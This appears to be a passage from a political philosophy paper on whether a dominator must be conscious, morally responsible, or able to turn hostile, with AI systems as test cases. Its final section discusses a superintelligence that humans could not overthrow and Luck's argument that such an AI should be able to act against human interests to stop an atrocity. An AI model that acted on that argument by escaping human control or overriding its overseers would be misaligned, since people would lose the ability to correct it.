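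Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, takes the opposite view, arguing that an agent needs beliefs, desires and intentions to act intentionally, but that none of these has to be felt. A traveller who believes that Switzerland is a country packs her passport for Zurich without any experience of believing it. A teacher may want a marker to write on the whiteboard, and the wanting need not feel like anything. Semler adds that the most popular theories of belief define it in terms of internal representations, patterns of behaviour or causal roles, none of which involves experience. Some theories connect desire with pleasure, but if getting what we want causes the pleasure, the pleasure can't be the same thing as the wanting.

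The examples don't refute Searle, because the traveller could easily bring her belief about Switzerland to mind. They show that a conscious person can have beliefs she isn't experiencing, which Searle accepts, but not that something with no experiences could have beliefs. Semler's appeal to theories of belief is more relevant, though those who base all thought on experience already reject these theories.

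Republicans need not settle this dispute. In Searle's argument, behaviour cannot establish whether an agent wants water or wants H2O. Two agents that differed only in this kind of way would therefore behave alike in every situation, even when someone begged them to stop. If the fraud system only acts as though it wants to catch people hiding income, it will still freeze their accounts, and they will still have to work out how to avoid triggering a freeze. Searle may be right about what it takes to have a mind, but his argument rules out machines as dominators only if domination requires a will in his sense, and Pettit's functional definition was meant to avoid that requirement.

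### Whether moral understanding needs experience

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that algorithms function like philosophical zombies, which are imaginary physical duplicates of people but have no experiences, and that neither can be a moral agent. In her view, nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without knowing what pain feels like. An algorithm could successfully pursue a list of moral goals, but it would not understand why they mattered. She concludes that algorithms can be neither autonomous nor accountable, mainly because they lack sentience.

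*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) describes a standard view on which moral agents must be conscious, because they must be able to deliberate rationally and recognise what morality requires, and both abilities require consciousness.

Semler replies that there is more to the concept of pain than the feeling. When other people are in pain, we understand from the outside that they want it to stop, that causing it is bad, and how it affects what they do. An agent without experiences could understand this too. It could recognise pain from outward signs or brain activity, treat it as a reason against doing something, and change its plans. Véliz thinks that responding to moral reasons also involves feeling moved by them. Semler agrees that people often decide this way, but notes that they can also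 decide well when they don't feel moved, or when their feelings favour the wrong choice.

Semler's reply works better for recognising moral reasons than for understanding them. An agent could know that pain counts against an action, and always give it the correct weight, without understanding why anyone minds being in pain. Véliz can say that this understanding is what such an agent lacks. How serious the gap is depends on whether moral agency requires that understanding or only the ability to reason correctly about what other people care about.

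But even if Véliz is right, concluding that algorithms can't dominate requires the further premise that only moral agents can, which needs its own defence. The standard examples give it little support. A slaveholder who could not grasp what was bad about pain would be more frightening than an ordinary one, because the people he enslaved could not appeal to his sympathy, one of the few ways they might otherwise influence him. It would be strange to say that this made them freer.

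### Companies and their conscious members

Companies and states seem to be counterexamples to the view that dominators must have experiences. Republicans regularly describe them as dominators, and few people think a company feels anything. In a study by Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz, which List cites, participants were much less willing to say that groups had conscious feelings than that they had intentions. A later study suggested that these intuitions vary between cultures.

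List accepts that an agent could, without logical contradiction, function as we do and have no experiences, so the fact that companies function as agents doesn't settle whether they have any. To settle that, we need a principle that connects how a system works with what it experiences. Rather than rely on intuition, List uses integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and others. Roughly, the theory ties consciousness to how far a system combines information as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately. It also holds that where systems overlap, only the most integrated one is conscious. A person's brain is far more tightly integrated than a company, whose members exchange information slowly through talk and documents, so the theory implies that the employees have experiences and the company doesn't.

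List calls his argument tentative, since the theory is controversial. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. He thinks any materialist standard generous enough to include small mammals and intelligent aliens would probably include the United States too. *What it might be like to be a group agent* challenges List on his own terms, arguing that groups could in principle integrate information in the way that consciousness might require, though their experiences would probably be very unlike those of their members.

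In his earlier work, Pettit denied that group decisions involve any collective consciousness. But Schwitzgebel (2019), in *Flavors of Group Consciousness*, reports that Pettit endorsed a mild kind of group consciousness in a 2018 article. Schwitzgebel could not tell exactly what Pettit meant to say about experience.

The case against the experience requirement should not depend on who wins this argument. People complained about the power of companies long before anyone had a theory of integrated information, and they wouldn't withdraw their complaints if the theory turned out to be correct. This suggests that we don't rely on a belief that a company has experiences when we judge that it dominates its workers.

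When we judge that a company can dominate, we may be relying on the fact that its members are conscious. Semler acknowledges that companies contain consciousness in this way, and that someone could therefore argue that consciousness is still necessary because it gives rise to group agency. So Semler's argument doesn't depend on companies, and is meant to cover agents that contain no consciousness at all.

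The simplest version of this reply is that a company can dominate only if some conscious member shares its intention. Pettit's worker-owners are a problem for this version. Their shared reasons lead them to make a pay sacrifice that all three oppose, so none of them has the intention that the group acts on. But each of them consciously judges the separate reasons. A more careful version would therefore say that conscious people must make the judgments that lead to the group's decision, even if none of them wants the result.

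To test this version, imagine a letting company that gradually hands its work to software, which first screens applicants, then sets rents, and eventually decides whom to evict. The last human employee files the company's tax returns. When she retires, the tenants' position doesn't change. The defender could answer that she had already stopped mattering when the software took over evictions. That is a better answer, but the tenants may not have noticed any change then either. If the software responds to them as the old lettings manager did, and they have no more control over it, they have the same reasons to seek favourable treatment from it.

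Some philosophers hold that a group's intentions are derived from those of its members, as the meaning of a written sentence comes from the people who use it. This would make companies consistent with Searle's view. But a machine's goals also come from the people who designed it and chose what it should aim at. If derived intentions are enough for a company to dominate, the defender has to explain why they aren't enough for a machine.

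The best explanation available is probably that a company's staff are still there. A clerk who has to post an eviction notice can refuse, whereas a programmer who left years ago can't. This difference is important for tenants, who may be able to appeal to the clerk. But the clerk is someone who might resist the company's decision, and it would be peculiar if tenants were dominated only because someone was in a position to help them.

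If List is right about companies, they therefore count against the claim that a dominator must itself have experiences. They don't rule out the weaker claim that conscious people must be involved somewhere, which only a case with no conscious participants can test.

### A slaveholder without experience

Imagine a slaveholder who has no conscious experiences but otherwise behaves as slaveholders do. He gives orders, notices disobedience, threatens people with the whip and sometimes relents when they plead. He knows what the law lets him do, in the sense that he uses this information to decide how to treat the people he enslaves. They need his permission for whatever they do. They have as much reason to study his habits as they would if he were conscious, and learning that he isn't would not help them.

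Many philosophers deny that such a man is possible, because they think that anything organised like a human being would have experiences. But the example does not need a complete duplicate of a human being. A much simpler agent might match an ordinary slaveholder in the respects that matter to the people he enslaves, namely how he would treat them and what could make him behave differently.

A sharper objection is that the example begs the question. People who live below a cracked dam are in danger too, and republicans don't say that the dam dominates them. So the slaveholder's victims could be in just as much danger as before without being dominated by him. Republicans can answer this because they never relied on danger alone. They distinguished the slaveholder from the storm by saying that his victims need his permission, have to placate him, and have to worry that he will change his mind.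 All of this is still true if the slaveholder has no conscious experience, provided that an agent can give permission and change its mind without feeling anything. An opponent who denies that an agent can do this is relying again on Searle's view about intentions.

On Lovett and Pettit's account, contempt can make domination worse, but domination doesn't require it. They point out that slaveholders and husbands were often ambivalent about their position, and argue that this made no difference to whether slaves and wives were dominated. The mild slaveholder in the standard republican example may have no contempt for anyone either. One might still say that part of what is wrong with slavery is missing if this man feels nothing, since slaveholders often despise the people they enslave and enjoy their deference. A woman he enslaved might even find some comfort in learning that he doesn't look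 down on her.

Reversing Pettit's case of the person who learns too late that someone had power over them extends the example. Suppose the woman spends thirty years under this slaveholder and finds out after his death that he never had any experiences. Hardly anyone would tell her that he had never dominated her and that she had been free with respect to him all along, but she would have to conclude this if domination required a conscious dominator.

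The example calls for some caution, because it is difficult to picture a man who gives orders, threatens and relents without imagining that he feels something. Our intuitions may weaken if we replace him with a metal box. A defender of the experience requirement could then say that the human figure had distorted our intuitions. A republican could equally say that the box distorts them, since we are used to boxes that can't do any of these things. The example is strongest as a challenge to name a complaint that the woman would have about an ordinary slaveholder's power over her but doesn't have here.

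### Freedom and facts that nobody can check

The experience requirement would also make it very hard to tell who is free. Suppose two cities allocate housing with automated systems that behave identically, but only one of the systems has experiences. Only that city's tenants would be dominated, and no tenant, inspector or judge could establish which city it was. Republicans have a particular reason to dislike this result, because they look to the law to protect people from domination. Inspectors can find out what a system is able to do and whether tenants can overturn its decisions, but they have no agreed way to find out whether it has experiences.

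This objection isn't enough on its own, since facts can matter even when we don't know how to establish them. We may never be certain whether lobsters feel pain, but it still matters morally because it affects whether boiling them alive is cruel. Republican theorists already accept that people can be unfree without knowing it. In their cases, someone could discover the truth by finding out what the other agent was able to do, but it isn't obvious why freedom should have to be discoverable.

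The comparison with lobsters also shows that the objection needs the slaveholder example, because the difficulty of checking would prove little without it. A lobster's pain matters because of what it is like for the lobster. The complaint against domination belongs to the person under the power, whereas the experiences in question belong to the dominator. If those experiences affected the other person's situation, we would have to accept the uncertainty about whether the dominator has them, but the slaveholder example suggests that they don't.

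Nobody seriously doubts that husbands and employers have experiences, but it is harder to tell whether organisations, some animals and machines do. Requiring a dominator to have experiences could change the verdict about who dominates whom only in these harder cases, where it is difficult to tell whether the requirement is met.

Whether artificial systems can be conscious is uncertain, and there is no sign that this will be settled soon. List wrote in 2021 that conscious AI remained very hypothetical, and in 2025 Formosa and colleagues described the debate as continuing. They deny that current systems have even basic agency, but mainly because people set their objectives in advance and they don't engage with the world as living things do. They consider a bacterium that swims towards food an agent, though it presumably isn't aware of anything. They conclude that basic agency doesn't necessarily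 require consciousness, and they don't rule out that future systems could have a limited kind of moral agency without it.

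## Whether a dominator must be morally responsible

Even if a dominator needs no experiences, it might still have to be morally responsible. People can mean different things by this. They might mean that a dominator must be:

1. blameworthy, which means at fault for interfering, for keeping its power, or for something else it did or failed to do;
2. responsible for having its power, as a usurper is and an heir usually isn't;
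3. fit to be held responsible, whether or not it has done anything wrong and however it came by its power.

### A slaveholder who cannot free anyone

The mild slaveholder in the standard republican example could presumably free the people he enslaves, so a critic can always blame him for not doing so. A better test is a kindly slaveholder who inherited his position and cannot legally free anyone. From 1820, for example, South Carolina let owners free people only through an act of the legislature. North Carolina also restricted emancipation, and from 1808 the Quakers' Yearly Meeting there took legal ownership of people whom its members wanted to free but couldn't.

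A slaveholder might pay the people he enslaves for their work, never give them an order, and petition the legislature every year to let him free them. It would be hard to blame him for anything. But the law would still support him if he decided to sell one of them, so they live as they like only because he lets them. Republican theorists count that as domination, and they can't make an exception for him without giving up the point of their original example.

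A critic might say that he ought to smuggle everyone to a free state, whatever the risk to himself. Perhaps he should, but on Pettit's view he dominates them from the moment he learns about his inheritance. He could arrange to sell them within hours, before he had any chance to smuggle them out. If domination required blame, other people's freedom would also depend on his excuses. If he planned to take them across the border but broke his leg the day before, the injury would excuse him and thereby end the domination.

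The slaveholder isn't responsible for having his power, either. His neighbour bought people at an auction, and the law gives the two men identical rights. It would be absurd to say that only the people on the neighbour's farm are dominated. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man may reject patriarchy and work against it but still have unjust power over women, because people can't always choose the groups they belong to. How someone got his power may affect what he owes to the people under it, but it doesn't change what he can do to them.

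But the slaveholder is fit to be held responsible. He understands what is wrong with slavery, which is why he writes petitions, and if he sold someone, everyone could rightly blame him. His case therefore leaves open whether something without this understanding could dominate anyone.

### Which obstacles make people unfree

The idea that only responsible agents can take away freedom comes from a debate about constraints. A woman may be unable to climb Mount Everest because she is afraid of heights or because somebody stops her. Huseynli (2023) points out in *Bivalent Social Freedom* that many theorists call her unfree only if somebody stops her. Otherwise, they say she is merely unable to climb it. They disagree about how the other person has to be involved.

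In *On Freedom and Constraints*, Brookes (2025) reports an example from the philosopher Patrick Day. An employer locks up and goes home, forgetting that his secretary is working late. He is mortified the next morning, and she forgives him. In a second version, he locks her in on purpose because he thinks she has been slacking. She is furious and threatens to report him. Day concludes that the employer took away her liberty only in the second version.

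Two more versions bring out the other positions. In one, the employer searches the building properly before he locks up, but the secretary has fallen asleep in a storeroom where nobody could have expected her to be. In the other, the wind slams the door and jams the lock. The four main views then give these verdicts:

| What traps the secretary | Any obstacle counts | Another person must cause it | Someone must be morally responsible for it | Someone must intend it |
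|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her employer locks her in on purpose | Unfree | Unfree | Unfree | Unfree |
| Her employer forgets about her | Unfree | Unfree | Unfree | Unable |
| Her employer searches but doesn't find her | Unfree | Unfree | Unable | Unable |
| The wind jams the door | Unfree | Unable | Unable | Unable |

Philippe Van Parijs and Amartya Sen are the usual examples of theorists who count any obstacle as a limit on freedom. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer count only obstacles caused by other people's conduct, whether or not those people intended them or were at fault. Their view is neutral in that we can work out how free someone is without first making moral judgments about anyone's conduct.

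The intention view, which counts only intended obstacles as limits on freedom, is the strictest. Berlin wrote about "deliberate interference" and quoted Rousseau's remark that ill will maddens us but the nature of things does not. Brookes warns against treating Berlin as a consistent intention theorist, since on the same page he seems to require only that another human being's action cause the obstacle. The economist Friedrich Hayek's writings show why the choice of view can matter. On the intention view, poverty that results from millions of separate market transactions makes nobody unfree, because nobody intended the overall result.

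Stanley Benn, David Miller and Kristján Kristjánsson have defended versions of the responsibility view, on which an obstacle makes people unfree if someone can be held morally responsible for it. In Miller's version, set out in a 1983 article, a person who is responsible for an obstacle owes others a justification for it, but may have a good one and so not be to blame. Kristjánsson holds a person responsible, roughly, if there was a plausible reason to expect them to prevent or remove the obstacle. By that test, a caretaker who hears a secretary knocking to be let out of a room and walks on can make her unfree, even if the wind shut the door.

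An experience that led Huseynli to the subject shows why it helps to distinguish responsibility from blame. The police had arrested a friend of his for drug trafficking, and at the trials the friend sat in a cage a few metres away, surrounded by soldiers. Huseynli thought the arrest was unjust, but he also felt that even if his friend had been a dangerous murderer, there would have been something wrong with others preventing them from shaking hands. If the friend had been guilty, the soldiers might have had an excellent justification for the cage, but they would still have made the two men unfree to shake hands.

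### Rulers who don't care

Day's example makes the intention view attractive partly because the forgetful employer is so sorry. Hindriks (2016), in *Freedom Under an Indifferent Dictator*, focuses on people who restrict others out of indifference. Suppose a ruler builds a reservoir, knowing that it will flood the only road out of a village. He has nothing against the villagers and doesn't aim to trap them. On a strict intention view, he hasn't made them unfree.

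Hindriks agrees with Berlin that people who restrict others on purpose show ill will and so disrespect them. But he argues that restrictions due to indifference are disrespectful too. He therefore prefers the responsibility view, which counts both kinds of restriction, and thinks it best explains how freedom is connected with respect. He also rejects Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees's argument that we need the intention view to explain why people can't become freer just by changing what they want.

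An intention theorist could reply that the ruler does cut the villagers off intentionally, in the ordinary sense of the word. Most participants in a 2003 study by Joshua Knobe used the word this way. They said that a company chairman harmed the environment intentionally when he approved a profitable programme, knowing that it would do so and not caring. But when the programme would help the environment, and the chairman cared just as little, few participants said that he helped it intentionally. If people call a side effect intentional partly because they blame someone for it, then widening the intention view to include such side effects brings judgments about responsibility back in.

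*Gruesome Freedom* challenges the link between freedom and respect that Hindriks relies on. It argues that people care both about having a wide range of options and about being respected by others, and that theories of freedom as non-interference combine these concerns in a way that does justice to neither. If that is right, the fact that only some obstacles express disrespect doesn't show that only those obstacles make people unfree.

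### From obstacles to dominators

The debate about constraints is mostly about obstacles that already exist, while domination is about power that its holder may never use. But the responsibility view leads to a conclusion about dominators if we apply it to interference:

1. To interfere with someone is to impose an obstacle for which one can be held morally responsible.
2. Only an agent that is fit to be held responsible can do that.
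3. To dominate someone is to have unchecked power to interfere with them.
4. So only an agent that is fit to be held responsible can dominate anyone.

The other views don't lead to this conclusion. The intention view does not rule out animals, because an animal can block someone's way on purpose. Carter and Kramer consider only obstacles that people cause. This restriction rules out animals but doesn't explain what is special about people.

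In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit came close to accepting the first step. He wrote that interference has to be more or less intentional. It can't happen by accident, as when one person falls in another's path, and it must at least be the sort of action for which we can sensibly allege negligence. Taken literally, this implies that whoever interferes must be fit to be held responsible, because it only makes sense to accuse someone of negligence if they could have been expected to take care. Nobody can sensibly accuse a bear of negligence for trampling a tent. The remark doesn't support the idea that dominators must be blameworthy, since a sensible allegation can be false, and it doesn't concern how dominators got their power.

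Pettit's reason for making the remark supports only the weaker claim that a dominator must act on purpose. He wanted to distinguish what people may try to do to one another from the effects of chance, incapacity and scarcity. What any other agent does on purpose also differs from those effects, whether or not the agent understands morality. He was also writing about human beings, who are nearly all fit to be held responsible, so he didn't need to say which of their features a dominator must have.

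In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit contrasts his account with those of theorists such as Van Parijs, who hold that an agent can interfere without doing so knowingly. This suggests that interference must be knowing, which is a different standard from the one in 1997. The forgetful employer is negligent, but he doesn't knowingly lock anyone in. A clever animal might knowingly keep someone in a room, though nobody could accuse it of negligence. Pettit also doesn't mention moral understanding when he sets out "all that is required" for councils and lifesavers to dominate people.

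Pettit's 2001 book *A Theory of Freedom* could cause confusion because it explains freedom itself as fitness to be held responsible. That definition is about the free person, and it doesn't settle whether a dominator must also be fit to be held responsible.

### The bear outside the cabin

The best argument for requiring a dominator to be fit to be held morally responsible is that, without this requirement, some wild animals seem to be dominators. A hiker is staying in a remote cabin when a bear that wants his food settles down outside. When he tries the back door, the bear goes round there too. It has learned from previous visitors that people go back inside if it charges at them, and it uses what it has learned.

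The bear has a functional will, because it pursues a goal and adapts to what the hiker does. Unlike the park gate, it keeps track of where he is going and heads him off. It has usable information about its power, and the hiker cannot control that power. So he watches its moods, throws it some food, and waits for it to let him leave. Republicans describe life under a slaveholder in uncomfortably similar terms.

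A hiker who meets a bear is in danger, but hardly anyone would say that he is dominated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes domination as a complaint against other people, so the bear would count as a misfortune, like a storm. A definition that makes the bear a dominator must leave something out. The obvious suggestion is that a dominator must be able to understand why he shouldn't treat people as he does, which a slaveholder can do and a bear can't.

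A republican could not rule out the bear as a dominator by requiring only free will. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines free will in purely descriptive, non-moral terms and accepts that non-human animals can have it. Moral responsibility also requires a capacity for moral cognition, which, according to the paper, animals largely lack. On that account, the bear might have free will, but a requirement of moral understanding would exclude it.

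### An insane autocrat and a child monarch

But some human rulers also lack moral understanding. Under the M'Naghten rules, which English judges laid down in 1843, a defendant is not guilty if a disease of the mind kept him from knowing what he was doing or that it was wrong. An autocrat might know what he is doing but have the delusion that everyone around him is an actor and that nobody really gets hurt. He can still plan, hold grudges and enjoy flattery. He has people arrested when they bore him, so his subjects are always careful not to.

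Suppose a ruler is so mentally ill that a court might well find him not responsible for what he did. His subjects still live under a tyrant, and tyranny is a standard example of domination. If a dominator had to be fit to be held responsible, his subjects would have become free of his domination when he fell ill, and would lose that freedom if his doctors cured him. But they would have good reason to hope for a cure, since they could then at least try to reason with him.

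The usual reply is that a king who isn't morally responsible has responsible officials behind him, and they may be the real dominators, since soldiers make the arrests and ministers sign the warrants. This is persuasive if the officials can stop him. If they quietly ignore his orders and govern for him, they have taken over his power, and the complaint is then against them.

But an autocrat can keep his officials under control. Each minister might be willing to resist if the others would, but none dares to ask, because a colleague might report him. Lovett and Pettit's reasoning about the jogger and her neighbours implies that the ministers then do not jointly have power over what the autocrat does. Each minister can harm the people he is sent to arrest, but the autocrat decides who they are, and he can have any minister arrested too.

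Someone could instead say that the autocrat is fit to be held responsible in a looser sense, because he is human and would understand morality if he were well. This correctly counts him as a dominator and still excludes the bear. But it is hard to see why his subjects' freedom should depend on what he would be like if he were well, when their problem is what he might do while ill.

Child monarchs are a weaker counterexample. Usually a regent rules for them and holds the power, but sometimes people obey the child. Pu Yi became emperor of China at the age of two and kept his court in the Forbidden City for years after his abdication. He wrote in his memoirs that as a boy he had eunuchs flogged. He once wanted to give a eunuch a cake with iron filings in it, to see the man's face when he bit into it. His wet nurse objected that the man would break his teeth, and persuaded him to use dried beans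 instead.

The eunuchs were in danger from this boy, who did not fully understand what he was doing. But other adults carried out the floggings, and many of them could have refused or appealed to somebody more senior. Much of the eunuchs' grievance was with the adults who indulged him. Still, adults sometimes obey a child without question, and then the child has the power to decide. It would be odd to say that a young king begins to dominate his servants only when he is old enough to know better, since they might become safer at that age.

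### Other ways to exclude the bear

The bear and the slaveholder differ in many ways besides moral understanding, so the fact that only the slaveholder dominates doesn't show that domination requires moral understanding. The autocrat lacks it and still seems to dominate people. A better condition would therefore exclude the bear but include the autocrat.

Requiring more awareness could distinguish the autocrat from the bear. The bear knows that people retreat when it charges, but it may not know that the hiker is choosing between options, or that its own behaviour affects which ones he has. The autocrat knows both. But this requirement is risky, because scientists might discover that bears, or at least chimpanzees, understand more about other creatures' choices than we thought. Such a discovery seems unlikely to persuade many people that a chimpanzee which had cornered a zookeeper was dominating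 him.

Another option is to say that domination happens only within social relationships. The autocrat shares laws, customs and institutions with his subjects, while the bear shares none of these with the hiker. But on Pettit's view, requiring a lasting relationship or shared institutions would exclude too much. He thinks that a mugger can dominate someone by taking advantage of a passing opportunity, even though the two may be strangers who never meet again. Gädeke disagrees, so republicans who follow her could accept the requirement.

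A weaker version would require only that the agent be able to take part in an exchange of demands and permissions. The mugger demands his victim's wallet. The autocrat's subjects can ask him for permission to travel, offer him something in return, or promise to behave, and he can understand them and refuse. The hiker can distract the bear with food but can't ask it for anything. Republicans mean it literally when they say that people under a slaveholder act only with his permission, and a bear that wanders off doesn't thereby give the hiker permission to leave.

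This condition fits the examples better than moral understanding does, and it comes from the republicans' own description of what domination is like. Its main drawback is that it makes some cases hard to classify. A slaveholder who ignored everything the people he enslaved said to him would still dominate them, so the condition has to be about what he can understand, not whether he listens. A fraud system that freezes accounts and learns from how taxpayers respond would be more like the bear if it cannot take in a request, and more like the autocrat if it can also read their letters and make deals with them. Some people will think that taxpayers are equally under its power either way, and they may prefer to accept that the bear dominates the hiker too, in a small and harmless sense of the word.

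### Whether companies and machines can be responsible

If dominators do have to be fit to be held responsible, then whether companies can dominate depends on whether they are fit. Pettit argued in "Responsibility Incorporated" (2007) that many of them are. On his account, an agent is fit to be held responsible for a choice if:

- it is an autonomous agent, and the choice gives it the chance to do something good or bad, or right or wrong;
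- it has the understanding and the evidence it needs to judge its options in those terms;
- it has enough control to choose on the basis of those judgments.

A property company deciding whether to evict a family plainly faces such a choice. It can also make moral judgments, since its directors can vote on whether an eviction would be fair, just as they vote on whether it would be profitable. It is harder to show that the company has control, because it acts only through people, who control their own actions. This seems to leave nothing for the company to control.

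Pettit answered with an analogy. When water boils in a sealed flask and the flask breaks, a particular molecule hits the glass where it cracks, but the boiling more or less guaranteed that some molecule would. Similarly, a particular clerk posts the eviction notice, but the company's decision and procedures ensure that somebody else would have posted it if she had been ill. Both can be responsible, because the clerk controls whether she posts the notice herself and the company controls whether the family gets one.

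These conditions don't require an agent to have human members, so we can apply them to an AI system. The tax authority's fraud system faces choices that matter morally, because it can stop people from paying their rent. If it represents only fraud rates and how taxpayers respond to audits, it can't judge whether freezing an account would be fair, so it isn't fit to be held responsible.

The system's designers could add a component that assesses whether each freeze is fair. Véliz would deny that this component understood its assessments, because she holds that moral understanding requires sentience. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues, by contrast, that an AI system could in principle have two "moral powers" without being sentient. The first involves an effective desire to act from principles of justice. The paper doesn't claim that any present system clearly has either power.

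Even if the component's assessments were good enough to meet the second condition, the system would fail the third if it froze accounts whenever this reduced fraud, regardless of the assessments. A company has the same defect if nobody reads its ethics committee's reports. Engineers could test the system for this defect by changing an assessment and seeing whether the decision changed.

A more basic objection is that designers choose a machine's goals. If a hypnotist secretly planted a desire in someone, most of us would hesitate to blame the victim for acting on it, and a machine might seem to be always in the victim's position. Founders also choose a company's goals, but its members can later question and change them. A machine would be similar to a company in this respect if it could examine its goals and revise them in light of its moral judgments, but not if it could only look for better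 ways to reach a fixed target. So a machine could meet Pettit's conditions in principle, but many systems that make important decisions about people would not.

This is awkward for anyone who thinks dominators must be fit to be held responsible. On their view, the fraud system that can't judge fairness would dominate nobody. If its designers then gave it moral judgment, and it began to spare people who didn't deserve a freeze, it would become a dominator. Taxpayers would be less free than before, even though they could now try to change its decisions by appealing to fairness.

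### Moralised and non-moralised theories

Nearly all theorists agree that domination is wrong, or at least grounds for serious complaint. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they can still disagree about whether its definition should include its wrongness. Moralised theories include it, for example by defining domination as illegitimate or unjustified power. Non-moralised theories, such as Pettit's and Lovett's, identify domination by who has what power over whom, and leave what is wrong with it as a further question.

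A moralised theory can lead quite directly to the requirement that a dominator be morally responsible. If domination is by definition a wrong that the dominator does to somebody, the dominator must have violated a duty. A bear can't dominate, because it can't understand duties and so has none. An autocrat too ill to understand his duties would presumably be excused in the same way. Someone who starts from this definition may be willing to accept that the autocrat doesn't dominate his subjects, and to describe their situation in other terms.

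But a theory can require that the power be illegitimate without requiring that its holder be morally responsible. If domination just means having illegitimate power over people, an insane autocrat dominates his subjects, because his power over them is illegitimate even if he can't violate a duty. Rainer Forst's theory is harder to classify. It holds that people have a basic right to justification and that domination denies it to them. This could mean that only an agent that can justify itself can dominate anyone. It could also mean that people whose ruler can't give reasons have lost this right more completely than anyone else.

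Henry Richardson holds instead that dominators must claim a right to change what others are obliged to do. This excludes the bear, which makes no claims, and includes the autocrat, who issues decrees. Whether it includes machines depends on what authority requires. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) raises the possibility that only agents capable of moral responsibility can exercise authority, a capacity that AI systems arguably lack. That is plausible if authority means a right to be obeyed. But Kolodny, as Pettit reports, uses the word for power that rests on people's habits and has become routine between them. A system whose notices everyone treats as binding has authority in Kolodny's sense, whether or not it can be morally responsible.

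Non-moralised theorists can't derive a responsibility requirement from their definition of domination in this way. They could still add one without moralising their theory, because saying that an agent can grasp moral reasons describes the agent without judging it. But they would struggle to find a reason to add it, because they define domination by what someone is able to do to other people, and the autocrat can do just as much after he loses his moral understanding as before.

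They can also explain why domination seems to call for someone to blame without requiring that the dominator be that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that dominated people typically have cause to resent the dominator or the institutions that make domination possible. The autocrat's subjects may see no point in resenting a man who thinks they are actors, but they can resent the nobles who gave one man so much power.

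## Whether a will that cannot turn hostile dominates

The subjects of an insane autocrat have to worry about what he will decide next. A ruler who could never decide to harm his subjects might not dominate them, because an agent might dominate people only if it could come to want to interfere with them. Many philosophers place a similar condition on responsibility, holding that people are responsible for what they do only if they could have willed something else. The example of the kindly slaveholder doesn't settle whether domination has such a condition, because he could always change his mind.

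It is hard to find a human whose will is fixed in this way, so philosophers have instead discussed a perfectly good God and a future AI that is far more intelligent than people and that its designers have made friendly.

### The pets of a friendly machine

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky remarked that if we were lucky, intelligent machines might decide to keep us as pets. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that even the lucky outcome would be bad, because such machines would still be our masters. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out the argument in steps, which come to roughly this:

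1. We should want to be free, so we should not want anything to dominate us.
2. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in our choices dominates us.
3. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
4. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Luck compares developing such a system to boarding a plane. People accept a small risk of a crash because they will probably arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived, they would stay at home without asking about the odds. Similarly, if Sparrow is right about the best case, we can decide against developing the system without knowing how likely the worse cases are.

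The third step looks doubtful if the machine is friendly. Sparrow replies that a dictator who interferes only for our own good is still a dictator. The machine might also ask us what we want before it acts. But citizens of a free state can ultimately overthrow a government that stops listening, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence.

Sparrow thinks that for us to be free, a superintelligent machine would have to be unable to act against our interests, but he doubts that we could build one like that. He also doubts that something with hardwired limits on what it can desire would be an agent. If it weren't an agent, it couldn't dominate anyone, but it wouldn't be a genuine superintelligence either.

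Pettit's definition of an agent gives this last doubt little support, because it doesn't require that a system could have adopted the opposite goal. For example, a driverless car can work out a route even if it could never adopt the goal of stranding its passengers.

### Luck's comparison with God

In reply, Luck first applies the same argument to God. The comparison has some connection to republicanism, since Pettit suggested in 1997 that perhaps only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the republic he was describing.

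Luck borrows a fairly minimal conception of God from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, on which God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Because God is all-knowing, he knows which action is best. Because he is perfectly free, he has no irrational impulses and always does what he believes to be best. It follows that he is perfectly good. On this conception, God must be able to intervene in the world but need never have done so.

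Everything Sparrow says about the machine then seems to apply to God. His goodness doesn't take away his power to interfere. He might consult people before flooding the world, but they couldn't remove him if they disliked his decision, or look him in the eye as equals. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should apparently hope that God doesn't exist. Some people will be content with that, but Luck points out that anyone who wants God to exist, whether or not they believe he does, has to reject a step in the argument.

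The comparison also weakens Sparrow's doubt about hardwired limits. Kraay, in *Divine Freedom*, describes an influential model of God as a personal being who created the world and is perfectly good by nature. Such a God cannot want anything immoral, but theists rarely conclude that he isn't an agent. Luck adds that most of us couldn't form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, and we are still agents. Lacking that one desire is a much smaller limit than being unable to want anything unfriendly, but God's inability to want anything immoral is also a broad limit.

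A will that can't turn hostile may still interfere. A perfectly good God never acts out of malice, but he may block people's choices whenever he judges it right, and they have no control over his judgment. In the Bible, Job complains that there is no arbiter to settle his dispute with God. He could make the same complaint about a God who could not do wrong.

### Whether the right master would be so bad

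Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, but denies that this has to be bad. Humanity could use such a machine to transform itself, become decadent, and decide to destroy every civilisation that might threaten its comforts. If the machine can't act against human interests, humanity wipes out or subjugates all other sentient life. It is better if the machine can act against those interests and stops the attack, although humanity is then less free.

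Luck therefore revises the first step of the argument to say that we should want as much freedom as is compatible with the existence of an agent that would interfere only when it was right to do so. Luck draws a parallel with Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because removing it altogether would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. Gheaus adds that parents should keep this domination to a minimum. Luck uses the parallel only to argue that domination is sometimes acceptable, not to claim that adults are like children.

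Republicans can agree with much of this. They think a state may stop people from killing others without dominating them, as long as the citizens control its power. Luck's example shows that somebody should be able to stop humanity from attacking other civilisations, but not that this power has to be unchecked, since the other civilisations could share control of it. Luck's argument is stronger where no controlled power would be strong enough to prevent an atrocity. A republican may then have to admit that preventing it matters more than freedom. Luck isn't confident, though, that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to trust with such power.

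This part of Luck's reply is about whether domination is always bad. To find out whether a fixed will dominates at all, we need to know when an agent's own character can deprive it of a power.

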